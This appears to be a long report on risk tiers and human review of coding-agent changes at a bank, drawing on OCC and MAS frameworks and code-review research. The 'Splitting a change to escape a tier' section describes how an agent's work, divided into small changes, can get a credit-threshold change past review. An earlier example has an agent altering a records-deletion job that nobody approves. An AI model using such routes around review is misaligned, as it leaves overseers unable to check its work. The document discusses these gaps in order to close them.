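The job that deletes phone recordings shows a different problem. The bank keeps recordings for six years, but an agent edits the job to delete them after six months. The job also erases the backups, because the bank wants the data gone once the period ends. This change is internal and irreversible, and the agent worked with personal data. If the bank is confident in those ratings and no strategic function depends on the recordings, the change goes to Tier 3. Nobody approved the change, and a customer who disputes what the bank told her last year no longer has the recording as evidence.

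Kang reserves Tier 3 for changes that rate low on every dimension, which excludes this case, but his algorithm doesn't check that condition. This is the most serious of the failures, because in the date library and transfer screen cases a person still has to approve the deployment.

### Repairing the rule

The order of the rules causes two of the three failures. Kang's proof sketch for monotonicity assumes that the rules run from the strictest tier to the lightest, but two of the rules that can assign Tier 1 come after three that assign Tier 2. The bank can fix this by checking every rule and taking the strictest result. The deletion job needs one new rule, which puts irreversible internal changes in at least Tier 2.

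The repaired version is shorter than the original:

- **Tier 1** if the code is strategic, if confidence is below the threshold, or if the code is one step from a strategic function.
- **Tier 2** if no Tier 1 condition applies and the code is customer-facing, the change is irreversible, the code is indirect and the agent worked with personal data, or the code is more than one step from a strategic function.
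- **Tier 3** otherwise.

Here is what it does to the counterexamples:

| Change | Printed rule | Repaired rule |
|---|---|---|
| Month counting in the date library, once the app uses it too | 2 | 1 |
| Transfer screen with an uncertain rating | 2 | 1 |
| Deletion of phone recordings | 3 | 2 |

Monotonicity now holds. Give Tier 3 a strictness of 0, Tier 2 a strictness of 1 and Tier 1 a strictness of 2. Each rule that applies contributes its number, and the result is the highest of them:

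*strictness = max(r₁, r₂, … , rₙ)*

If the bank raises one of the four ratings while its confidence and the dependency map stay the same, more rules may apply. Only the rule for indirect code and personal data can stop applying, and only when proximity rises to direct. The rule for customer-facing code then contributes the same number, so the highest number can't fall.

The repair slows some work. In Kang's illustrative timings, a Tier 2 task takes about 45 minutes and a Tier 1 task about four hours, so a bank that is often unsure of its ratings would notice the difference. The bank also has to be careful about the direction of dependencies, because Kang's algorithm looks for a path "to" a strategic function without specifying which way the path runs. For example, the app screen that shows a loan offer calls the loan service, but the loan service doesn't rely on the screen. If the bank counts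 both directions, the repaired rule could put much of the app in Tier 1.

### The OCC's four tiers

The framework that the OCC published for its bank examiners in November 2026 classifies uses of AI, whereas Kang classifies individual coding tasks. Crowell & Moring set out its four tiers, which are illustrative:

| Tier | Typical profile | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1, critical | Acts directly and at least partly by itself; hard to reverse; high customer or financial impact | Autonomous payments, real-time credit decisions |
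| 2, high | Acts directly or strongly influences decisions; human on the loop; moderate to high impact | AI-assisted underwriting, code assistance for internal code or data access changes |
| 3, moderate | Supports decisions with a mandatory human in the loop; reversible; limited data sensitivity | Summarising internal documents for credit memos |
| 4, low | No direct action; no exposure of customer or financial data; fully human-controlled | General code assistance, answering employees' questions |

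Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists the factors that may go into a rating: the consequence of the decision, reversibility, customer and financial impact, autonomy, data sensitivity, explainability, provenance (where the system comes from), the scope of the system's permissions, and interdependencies. The OCC leaves the weighing of these factors to judgment. According to the National Law Review, it sets no mandatory scoring formula and no fixed controls for each tier.

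Kang's approach is better than averaging the factor scores or taking the highest one because it specifies which combinations of ratings matter, and the repair keeps that advantage. Suppose a bank scores each factor from 1 to 4, and an agent's work on the loan threshold scores 4 for consequence, reversibility and impact, and 1 for the other six factors. The average is 2, which looks fairly safe despite the three top scores. Almost every use will score 4 on at least one of the nine factors, so taking the highest score would give nearly all of them the top rating.

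Code assistance appears in two of the OCC's tiers. An assistant that suggests lines to an engineer, who decides whether to use them, fits Tier 4. One that changes internal code or access to data is in Tier 2. Crowell & Moring conclude that a tool's rating should depend on its permissions and its possible effect on live systems, whatever the bank calls it.

This is closer to Kang's position than the labels suggest, even though Kang lets agents change internal tooling without anyone's approval. The OCC's Tier 2 profile has only a human on the loop, and Kang's Tier 3 also has monitoring. However, Kang's monitoring calls in a person only when it finds a problem, while the OCC's human on the loop has to monitor actively. A bank that followed Kang's table and had nobody watching its build pipeline might struggle to explain that to an examiner.

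If the bank assigns one tier to each coding agent, that tier applies to everything the agent does. An agent that can write to every repository has to be rated for the worst it could do, which is probably damage to the loan service, and it keeps that high rating even when it edits a test environment. The bank could avoid this by giving separate agents separate permissions, so that the one working on test environments can't open the loan service.

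### Singapore's guidelines

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued its guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026, after a consultation that began in November 2025. They cover all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. Banks have until October 2027 to set up inventories and risk assessments, and until October 2028 to introduce the controls on testing, monitoring and human oversight.

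The consultation draft asked firms to assess three things. Waystone's *WCS Consultation MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026) summarises them as follows:

- **Impact** on customers, operations and compliance.
- **Complexity**, such as an opaque model or problems with its data.
- **Reliance**, or how far critical decisions and customer outcomes depend on the AI.

Reports of the final version describe the assessment differently from the draft. The Straits Times mentions the consequences of poor performance and the autonomy a firm grants the system, but doesn't use the draft's three headings of impact, complexity and reliance. A bank should therefore check its scheme against the final wording before it builds forms around those headings.

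Complexity is the most debatable of the three criteria for agent-written code. The coding agent is among the most opaque kinds of software, but the rule it writes may be a single comparison with 620. If the bank rates the agent, every change is high in complexity, but if it rates the code, the change that matters most is low. The OCC avoids this problem by focusing on the consequences of failure.

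The final guidelines call for stringent scrutiny and robust controls for credit decisions, while basic policies are enough for AI that drafts emails or summarises internal meetings, The Straits Times reports. A coding agent could belong near either end of this range, depending on what it is allowed to change. MAS plans to consult on extra guidance for AI agents in 2027, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026).

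### When human review lowers the rating

The OCC allows a risk rating to depend on the degree of human oversight, so a bank can end up using the effect of its reviewers as a reason to remove them. Suppose agent-written changes to the loan service would cause 12 harmful faults a year without human review, and reviewers stop a third of them, leaving 8. The bank requires human review for any use that causes more than 10 a year. If it rates the loan service with reviewers in place, it gets 8 and concludes that it doesn't need them, even though removing them would bring the number back to 12.

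If the bank rates the service again after removing the reviewers, it has to bring them back, which lowers the rating and makes them look unnecessary again. If it doesn't, the service keeps a low rating that depends on reviews that no longer happen. Removing the reviewers should count as a material change, which Morrison Foerster note may lead a bank to reassess a use.

The OCC's own tiers could lead to this. Tier 3 has a mandatory human in the loop, while the riskier Tier 2 has only a human on the loop. A bank that treated the tiers as instructions would have a person approve every output for its moderate-risk uses but only monitor its high-risk ones. The arrangement makes sense for an examiner, who is describing the risk of a use as the bank runs it today. It becomes a problem when a bank uses such a rating to decide how much review to require.

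Rating *inherent risk* first avoids the circular reasoning. Inherent risk is the risk before the bank counts controls such as human review, and *residual risk* is what remains afterwards. In the example, the inherent risk is 12 faults a year and the residual risk is 8. The bank should use the inherent risk to decide whether it needs reviewers, then use the residual risk to decide whether they are enough. If 8 faults a year is still too many, the bank needs another control besides review.

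Banks already know the idea of combining risk criteria from their work on models. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* relates a model's overall risk to its inherent risk, its purpose and the bank's exposure to it. The guidance doesn't cover coding agents, so it is only a precedent here.

When the bank assigns a tier, it has to leave out only the controls that depend on the tier. Human review is the main example, and monitoring may be another. If the app's date filter has no permission to move money, the bank can count that limit because it stays in place whatever tier the filter gets.

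Kang's inputs don't include human review, so his rule avoids the most obvious form of the problem, but a milder form remains in his reversibility rating. A bank might rate a change as fully reversible because its monitoring would reveal a fault within an hour. That rating helps put the change in Tier 3, which gets only "basic" monitoring in Kang's worked example, while Tier 1 gets 72 hours of enhanced monitoring. The fault might then take a week to find. The bank should rate reversibility using the monitoring the change would get in the lowest tier.

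Rating residual risk requires evidence that the review works, and the number of reviewers employed doesn't show that. Crowell & Moring suggest that records of approvals and interventions can help to show that oversight was effective.

### Six changes under each scheme

The next table shows inherent risk ratings for six of the bank's changes, assuming the agent could deploy each one by itself. The ratings in the OCC and Singapore columns are judgments, because neither regulator has classified these changes.

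| Change | Kang, as printed | Kang, repaired | OCC | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the minimum score to 620 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Strict controls |
| Month counting in the date library, which the app also uses | 2 | 1 | 1 | Strict controls |
| Missing scores in the nightly feed | 2 if the bank rates the feed indirect, 3 if internal | 2 | 1 | Strict controls |
| Date filter in the mobile app | 2 | 2 | 2 | Basic policies may be enough |
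| Test reruns in the pipeline that releases the loan service | 3 | 3 | 2 | Strict controls, if the assessor sees the link to lending |
| Deletion of phone recordings | 3 | 2 | 1 or 2 | Between the two |

Every scheme ranks the loan threshold highest, which is reassuring but only a weak test of the schemes. They disagree most about internal software, where Kang's printed rule is the most lenient.

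The nightly feed shows an advantage of the repaired rule. Engineers could disagree about whether a feed that only staff see is "indirect" or "internal", and under the printed rule, whether any human approves the change depends on their answer. Under the repaired rule, the label doesn't matter as long as they agree that a wrongful refusal is irreversible. If the bank also records that the loan service reads the feed's database table, the change is one step from credit approval and correctly goes to Tier 1.

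The pipeline's test reruns stay in Tier 3 even after the repair, because no rule puts them in a stricter tier. Changing the rule won't fix an incorrect rating, so the bank would have to rate the pipeline itself as strategic.

None of the six falls in Tier 3 or 4 of the OCC's scheme. Both tiers describe work where a human controls the outcome, so they don't fit an agent that deploys by itself. That leaves only two of the OCC's four tiers for rating the inherent risk of this kind of work. A bank that wants to sort thousands of agent-written changes needs a finer classification, and the repaired version of Kang's rule is a reasonable place to start.

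### Wrong labels that nobody doubts

The fail-safe in line 5 can't catch a wrong label that nobody doubts or a link missing from the dependency map. If an engineer confidently mislabels the pipeline as internal and harmless, the rule works as designed but on the wrong input. Kang explicitly excludes this case from the claim of fail-safety.

Labels that are too low also tend to last longer than labels that are too high. An engineer who waits four hours for approval of a corrected code comment will complain, and somebody will check the label, but nobody complains when a low label lets a change go live in eight minutes. Over a few years, the complaints would lower labels, with very little to raise them again.

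The Systemic Risk Centre (2025), a research centre at the London School of Economics, describes a similar error in finance. In the early 2000s, markets and regulators treated all AAA-rated debt as low risk, although the category included both ordinary corporate bonds and complex securities built from riskier slices of other mortgage-backed debt. The centre argues that such errors can persist and compound until they threaten the wider financial system. "Internal tooling" is also a broad label, and a bank that has applied it to 3,000 files is unlikely to recheck them all.

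Kang suggests running the classification in shadow mode first and comparing its results with human judgment. The bank could use that trial to check the confidence score. Of 200 ratings with 95% confidence, about 190 should be right. If only 170 are, a threshold of 90% offers much less protection than it appears to. The trial won't reveal mistakes that the human judges share, so at least one of them should understand lending as well as the pipeline.

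After that, the bank can check a random sample of Tier 3 changes each month. Suppose it makes 1,000 such changes and labels 20 of them wrongly. If someone outside the engineering team rates 100 of the 1,000 again without seeing the original labels, and recognises any wrong label in the sample, she has about an 88% chance of finding at least one. On average she'll find only two of the 20, so the sample alone won't fix the problem. But the bank can use each mistake she finds to look for others, because files with the same wrong label tend to be in the same place.

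### Splitting a change to escape a tier

Even correct labels can fail if an agent divides its work. Suppose the product manager asks for the lower minimum score, and the agent does the job in three separate changes:

1. It adds a minimum score of 640 to a settings file that many programs share. Nothing reads the new setting yet, so the change goes to Tier 3.
2. It makes the loan service read its minimum from that file. This change goes to Tier 1. The reviewer sees that every applicant will get the same decision as before, and she approves it.
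3. It changes the setting from 640 to 620. If the settings file isn't on the list of strategic functions and the map records only calls between programs, this goes to Tier 3.

A person carefully approved the one step in the loan service, which changed no decisions, but nobody approved the step that changed decisions. This can happen without the agent trying to avoid review, because engineers encourage small changes, which are easier to read and roll back.

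The simplest defence is to rate the original request instead of each pull request. Kang's rule takes a coding task as its input, so the bank can rate "lower the minimum score" once, as Tier 1, and apply that tier to all three changes. But a rating made before the agent starts can't cover anything it does beyond the request, so the bank should also rate the finished changes and apply the stricter rating.

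An up-to-date dependency map would also help, because Kang would raise the settings file's tier as soon as the loan service started reading it. But the map has to cover settings as well as calls, and the bank has to update it between the second and third changes, which an agent could make within ten minutes of each other.

Neither defence is reliable against an engineer who wants to meet a deadline and files three requests that each look harmless. The Federal Reserve's guidance on models recommends assessing risk both individually and in aggregate, and the bank can do the same with code. Before each release of the loan service, or of any settings it reads, the bank can compare everything the service now depends on with the last version that a person approved in full. The reviewer would then see that 640 had changed to 620, whichever file contained the change.

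## What human reviewers catch in agent-written code

A bank can choose the right change to review and the right person to review it, and still release a fault because she misses it. If reviewers stop only one faulty change in fifty, the bank gets little more than a signature from review. Nobody appears to have measured the share of faulty changes that people stop when reviewing agents' work in ordinary conditions. An estimate has to draw on older research into human-written code, records of who reviews agents' changes, and a few experiments.

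### Inspections and modern code review

In 1976, Michael Fagan of IBM described formal code inspection, in which a small team studied the code in advance, went through it together in a meeting, recorded each fault and checked the corrections. Fagan reported that inspections found 82% of the faults in one small program at the insurer Aetna. That is a single result, and few firms today would hold a meeting for every change.

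Most firms now have one or two colleagues read the diff when they have time. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) examines this lighter kind of review at Microsoft. Developers and managers there named finding defects as the main reason for review, but only about 14% of the 570 review comments classified in the study concerned defects, while about 29% suggested improvements such as clearer or simpler code. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski et al., 2018) reports that Google originally introduced review to make engineers write code that others could understand.

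The 14% isn't a detection rate, and it doesn't measure how useful the reviews were, since one comment about a serious fault can matter more than nine about variable names. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) also cites earlier research that links wider review coverage and participation to better software quality after release. That link may exist partly because careful teams review more and would have produced good software anyway.

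Controlled experiments give a better idea of what a single reader misses. Braz and colleagues (2021) asked 146 developers to review code that failed to check its input properly, a common security hole. Even after being warned that the hole existed, 60 couldn't find it. In a second experiment (2022) with 150 developers, asking reviewers to focus on security made them about eight times as likely to find a vulnerability. Giving them a checklist as well brought no significant further improvement.

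People wrote and reviewed the code in these experiments, and the faults were security holes, so the results don't transfer directly to an agent's loan rule. They do suggest that reviewers miss many faults they could find if told what to look for. A bank could apply this with little effort by asking the reviewer of the 620 change to check what happens to an applicant who scores exactly 620.

### Who reviews agents' changes

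The largest body of evidence on agent-written code is AIDev, a public dataset of more than 932,000 GitHub pull requests. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 of its agent-written pull requests, all from fairly popular projects, and found that 61% had no recorded review. AI tools alone reviewed 59% of the rest, people alone reviewed 10%, and both reviewed 31%. People therefore reviewed only about 16% of all the pull requests examined.

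That looks alarming, but the comparison with human-written changes in the same projects is much less so:

| Recorded review | Agents' pull requests (9,616) | People's pull requests (5,574) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| AI tools only | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| People only | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| Both | 24.4% | 14.3% |

A person reviewed about 30% of the changes written by agents and 31% of those written by people (the sum of the last two rows). Much of the missing review seems to be due to the projects' usual practices, since many projects leave human-written changes unreviewed too.

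The human reviewers' comments differed more. In these shared projects, about 26% of human comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on people's changes. Excluding those instructions and commands to other automated tools, a change with a human reviewer had roughly 1.4 human comments if an agent wrote it and 2.4 if a person did. Even these counts overstate how much reviewing people did, because Duma and colleagues' category for ordinary review includes remarks such as "thanks" and "lgtm" (short for "looks good to me").

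The records can't show how carefully anyone read the code. An engineer may have read every line of an agent's change and merged it without leaving a review, or approved it without reading any of it. Open-source projects don't have a bank's legal duties, so a bank's review rate should be higher.

Developers say they review AI-written changes more strictly than human-written ones. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, and about 61% said they require more evidence before approving AI-written changes. 44% said they would block an AI-written change if some doubt remained, compared with 19% for a human-written one. These answers are self-reported, and reviewers with long queues may be less strict in practice.

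Some evidence suggests that reviewers spend longer when AI-written code is involved. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments over AI-generated code than over human-written code. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports a randomised trial at Meta in late 2024, in which reviewers looked at changes for 5.5% longer when the review tool also showed them AI-written fixes for their comments. The reviewers felt responsible for checking the fixes as well as the original code, and the extra time disappeared when Meta hid the fixes by default. Neither result measures how many faults reviewers caught. The extra rounds might mean that they found more, or only that the agent took longer to understand what they wanted.

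### What happens after the merge

Another way to judge review is to track how much merged code engineers later rewrite or revert. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) points out that most evidence on the quality of AI-generated code comes from controlled settings, which don't cover the months after a merge.

But later edits are hard to interpret. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) reports that agents' code appears to last a longer or shorter time than people's depending on the measure used. The human baseline also includes some AI-assisted work. In a sample of 200 supposedly human-written pull requests from AIDev, 5.5% showed signs that an AI tool had written the code or the description. Developers who use AI on their own machines may leave no such signs.

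According to the same paper, the public record can't show how closely people supervised the code from four common tools (Copilot, Cursor, Claude Code and Codex), so a low revert rate can't be credited to the reviewers. The rate would also miss the faults that matter most to the bank, because nobody reverts a loan rule that refuses the wrong applicants until someone notices the mistake.

### A comparison in which AI did the reviewing

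In a September 2026 paper, Kwon compared structured with unstructured review, but AI models did the reviewing in both conditions, so the results don't settle how people should review. A human quality-assurance engineer, who wasn't an expert programmer, made the answer key by reading five files from AI agent projects and listing eight problems. Kwon then counted how many of the eight each AI review found.

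The structured instructions named four areas to examine and told the model to challenge its own findings. The model fully identified two of the eight problems when given these instructions, and none when given a plain request to find defects. The difference nearly disappeared when Kwon ran three fresh passes per condition and had a grader score them blind. The structured reviews found 6 out of a possible 24 problems, and the plain ones found 5. In a later test of 184 runs, the structured instructions brought no advantage. Under strict scoring, choosing the stronger of two models made more difference than the instructions did.

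The experiment can't give a human detection rate, because the engineer's own list defined which problems counted. She noticed some that every AI review missed, such as a document that broke off partway through a section. The AI reviews also reported many problems that weren't on her list. Other AI models regraded about 75 of those reports without being told their source. They rejected only 8 as false, but rated most of the rest minor. This is weak evidence that people and AI reviewers notice different faults, because the experiment involved one engineer and five files.

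### Why agents' code may be harder to check

Careless programmers often leave clues, such as inconsistent variable names and missing tests, that make a reviewer slow down. An agent's mistake can appear in tidy code with a confident description and a full set of tests. The 620 fault, for example, is only a missing equals sign in otherwise correct code.

Respondents to Rahman and colleagues' survey described this difficulty, saying that plausible code was hard to validate without reliable knowledge of the project and a person accountable for it. For AI-written changes, 55% counted their own reasoning through critical cases as sufficient evidence, compared with 29% for human-written ones, and respondents relied less on test coverage. That is a sensible response to the 620 fault, which the tests all miss but which a reviewer can find by working through the case of an applicant at 620.

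Size makes such reasoning harder. Sadowski and colleagues found that the median change at Google altered 24 lines. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) describes a 19,000-line pull request to Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript. A member of the project's technical steering committee generated it with Claude Code. More than 80 developers signed a petition to ban AI-assisted contributions to the project. A reviewer who reads 300 lines an hour would need about 63 hours to read the pull request once. Few agents' changes are nearly that long, but an agent can produce one in an afternoon, and someone then has to read it or approve it without reading it.

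**The missing author.** A reviewer puzzled by a colleague's change can ask him what he was trying to do. His answer may reveal that he misunderstood the request, or that he rejected an obvious alternative for a good reason. If a coding agent wrote the change, she can ask a new session to explain it, but an agent that has only the code must infer the reasons much as she would, and may give a fluent justification for the wrong rule.

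In the survey, 29% of respondents named unclear ownership as a reason to pause review of an AI-written change, twice the share for human-written ones. The session record that Kainan and Hershman propose would help, because the reviewer could look up the instruction the agent received and the files it consulted. She might find the exact step where "620 or more" became "more than 620". They point out that the diff can't replace this record, because the same request can take a different path on the next run. But the reviewer would have to read the record as well as the code, and even a complete record doesn't show what the product manager meant.

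Labelling agents' changes is simpler. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a laboratory study in which 28 developers could not reliably recognise machine-generated code without help. In the same study, according to Rahman and colleagues, telling developers where the code came from improved some of their checking. The benefit may fade at a bank where agents write most of the code, because reviewers soon stop noticing a label that appears on nearly everything.

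### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other information contradicts it. A reviewer who would question a colleague's rule might approve the same rule without checking it if it came from an agent that had been right fifty times in a row.

The evidence for this in code review is weak. Singh and colleagues (2026) had 385 developers decide whether to accept a code revision, and varied the revision's complexity and whether it was labelled as written by a human or an AI. According to Rahman and colleagues' summary, the label had no statistically supported effect, while greater complexity led developers to accept more incorrect revisions. In an earlier study, 37 students accepted changes slightly less often when the changes were labelled as machine-written.

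These results make it doubtful that people trust code more simply because an agent wrote it. Reviewers may still trust agent-written code too much for other reasons. The experiments changed a label, but a bank's reviewer also sees passing tests, a clean security scan and a persuasive summary, any of which may reassure her more than it should. Her trust may also grow over months of working with the same agent. The effect of complexity is a separate worry, because a credit rule that combines income, past debts and missed payments is complex enough that a reviewer may give up following the logic and approve it.

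Evidence from credit decisions points more clearly to misplaced trust. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen had online participants predict outcomes in lending and pretrial release using an algorithm's risk score. However the researchers presented the score, participants couldn't effectively judge the algorithm's accuracy or their own, and they didn't adjust how much they relied on it to match its performance. The participants weren't loan officers and had no career at stake, but experience alone wouldn't necessarily fix the problem, because loan officers rarely learn which of their refusals were mistakes.

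### Green's objection to human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that research shows people mostly can't catch an algorithm's mistakes, though the policies assume they can. In his view, oversight rules then do harm by making flawed systems look safe enough to adopt. He shares Elish's concern that the overseer may take the blame when the system fails.

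For the bank, the danger is that human approval of every credit change becomes the reason for letting agents write credit code. Its directors might never have accepted an agent they knew to misread one request in fifty. They accept it because a reviewer checks its code, but nobody has tested whether she catches the misreadings.

Green proposes that an agency first justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and that the public review that case before the algorithm is adopted. He doesn't conclude that governments should remove human overseers. For a bank, the nearest equivalent would be for its risk committee to see a measured detection rate before the bank allows agents to change the loan service.

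In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price share much of his scepticism, but point out that besides correcting errors, a person may slow a process down, take responsibility for it, or protect the dignity of those it affects. They want the law to specify which of these jobs the person is there to do and equip them to do it. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz and colleagues (2024) argue that to be effective, an overseer needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, enough self-control and suitable intentions. On that view, failed oversight may only show that these conditions were missing.

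Code review also differs from the cases Green had in mind. A caseworker who doubts a risk score usually cannot check it, but a code reviewer can run the loan service with an applicant whose credit score is 620 and compare the result with the written request. Her task is therefore easier when someone has written down what the code should do.

These replies show only that human review can work, not that it works at a particular bank. Green's demand for evidence is reasonable, but a bank that drops human review because nobody has proved it effective needs equally good evidence for the automated checks it relies on instead.

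### Telling real review from a formality

Review is a formality unless the reviewer is competent and has enough information, enough time and the authority to refuse approval. The OCC asks for much the same, so that review doesn't become what Crowell & Moring call "a nominal click". According to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*, the OCC's framework also treats volume as a danger, since a large number of approvals may leave too little time to intervene.

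The Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, adds incentive to the list. Shankar S, in *Shankar S independent response*, quotes a report by the board that calls for "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene" and contrasts this with tick-the-box compliance. His complaint is that the report offers a menu of practices without a threshold, so a firm can adopt the practices and still end up with nominal oversight. A bank can meet part of that complaint by deciding in advance what evidence would show that each condition holds:

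| Condition | Evidence the bank could collect |
|---|---|
| Competence | Whether she finds known faults in lending rules |
| Information | Whether the original request was attached to the change and whether she opened it |
| Time | Minutes spent, compared with the size and difficulty of the change |
| Authority | How often a manager overturned her refusal |
| Incentive | Whether her bonus or appraisal suffers when a release is late |

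Rejection rates are the easiest measure to collect and the least informative. Suppose 2% of the changes a reviewer sees contain a serious fault. Over 200 changes, a perfect reviewer would reject about four. One who catches a third of the faults would reject one or two, and has about a one in four chance of rejecting none. A reviewer who never opens the diff also rejects none. After a single month without rejections, the bank can't tell which of the last two reviewers it has, though a year without any would be a bad sign.

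Review time is mainly useful for identifying reviews that were too short for the size of the change. Nobody can read 19,000 lines in ten minutes, but ninety seconds could be enough for a one-character correction. A long review time is weak evidence of a careful review, because the reviewer may have left the window open while doing something else. If the bank starts rewarding long reviews, more reviewers will do this.

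Planted faults are the best of the three measures because the bank knows in advance what the reviewer should find. Airport screening machines already use this method, inserting fake images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags and recording whether the operator notices. The bank could add known faults to some of the changes its reviewers receive and block those changes from merging even if somebody approves them. Every planted fault should pass the automated checks first, since a fault that the tests would catch anyway can't be used to measure what the reviewer adds. The planted faults should include misread requests, like the 620 fault, as well as ordinary programming errors.

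Measuring the catch rate precisely takes a fairly large number of planted faults. If reviewers catch 7 of 20, the measured rate is 35%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 15% to 59%. If they catch 35 of 100, the range narrows to about 26% to 45%. A bank probably can't measure each reviewer that precisely, so it should pool the results for a team.

Planting too many faults may inflate the detection rate. In Wolfe and colleagues (2005), people searching cluttered images for a target object missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. People seem to search less carefully for things they rarely find. If code review works similarly, a bank that plants a fault in every fifth change will make reviewers more alert than usual and overestimate how many faults they normally catch. It should plant faults sparingly over several months and count how often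 reviewers reject sound changes, because a reviewer who rejects everything would score 100%.

The same test can compare human reviewers with software. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) found that the strongest AI review agents detected about a third of known defects, but it gives no figure for people reviewing the same changes. A bank that gives its planted faults to both people and software would learn which ones only people catch.

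The employer can also vary the reviewer's workload. If she catches 3 of 20 faults in a week with two hundred changes and 12 of 20 in a week with forty, the difference is unlikely to be luck, and the employer should look at her workload before questioning her competence.

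## The cost of reviewing everything

If a reviewer misses faults because two hundred changes are waiting for her, the bank can employ more reviewers or use risk tiers to send her fewer changes. There are good reasons to consider employing enough reviewers to check every change, despite the expense.

### The case for reviewing every change

A bank that reviews every change can't put one in the wrong tier. A person has to approve the change whether an engineer calls the nightly feed "indirect" or "internal", and whether or not the dependency map includes the settings file. The reviewer might still miss the fault in the job that deletes phone recordings, but she would at least have read the code.

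The rule is also simple. An auditor only has to check that every merged change has an approval. Engineers have no label to argue about, and they can't avoid review by splitting a task into three harmless-looking changes. The bank doesn't need a registry of strategic functions, a confidence score or a monthly check of its labels. A tiered scheme needs all three, so it saves less than the number of skipped reviews suggests.

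Review also spreads knowledge of the code, which matters more when no engineer wrote it. Each edit to the build pipeline may be harmless, but after two years without review the bank could have a pipeline that none of its staff can repair.

The universal rule also has gaps. It covers only changes that go through review, so a manager can still alter the minimum score on an administration screen without review. Urgent fixes need exceptions, and somebody has to decide what counts as urgent. An approver can also sign off without reading the code, and so learn nothing about it.

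### Amazon's disputed rule

In March 2026, news outlets reported that Amazon had adopted nearly universal review for AI-assisted code. Junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer to sign off every AI-assisted change, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, which relays Financial Times reporting. The reports followed four serious incidents on Amazon's shopping site in one week. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that one of them kept customers from checking out for six hours.

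Amazon called reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools "false", and said that only one of the incidents involved such a tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool drew from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers don't need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, notes that this was Amazon's second public correction of the newspaper in about three weeks.

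Amazon seems to have tightened some of its controls. In internal documents obtained by CNBC and summarised by Roytburg, the company promised "controlled friction" for deployments to the most critical parts of the shopping site. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 systems that directly affect shoppers, during which engineers must get two reviews before deploying a change.

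Amazon is a poor example of universal review. It denies having a broad rule for engineers who use AI, and the reported two-reviewer rule is temporary and covers only its 335 most important systems, which is closer to risk tiers. The denial and the report can both be true because they concern different rules. A rule about AI-written code also wouldn't have applied to the engineer who trusted the wiki.

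### When the number of changes doubles

The best evidence on workload comes from an unnamed software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company made customer support software for businesses and put no limit on spending for AI tools, so the researchers treat its productivity gain as an upper bound for the industry.

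| Measure | Earlier level | Latest level |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

The first row shows a 2.09-fold increase in pull requests per developer. The company also had more active developers, so total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. Each reviewer's load therefore roughly doubled. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61. Combining the growth in lines per developer with the growth in staff suggests that each reviewer faced about 2.4 times as many changed lines as before.

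The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number she approved without a comment roughly doubled. Silent approvals are what one would expect from someone short of time, but they don't prove that she skipped the code, since a good change may need no comment.

An opponent of universal review could point out that there was no obvious harm. The merge rate fell by six percentage points, which He et al. call essentially flat, and the share of pull requests that reverted earlier work fell slightly. After an AI-written change merged, its author was more active overall, but no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. If a third of changes can skip human review without more reverts, much of that review may have been adding little.

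That inference is reasonable for faults that engineers notice within a few weeks, but weak for credit code, where wrongful refusals can stay hidden for much longer. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss incidents and long-term maintenance problems, and that the company may have been more likely to label safer changes as AI-written.

Review also got slower. They compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that AI-written ones took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to the merge. Among changes that received written human comments, the slowest tenth took more than about 63 hours from start to finish before the volume rose, more than 114 hours at the peak, and still more than about 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall times recovered because fewer changes went through this kind of review.

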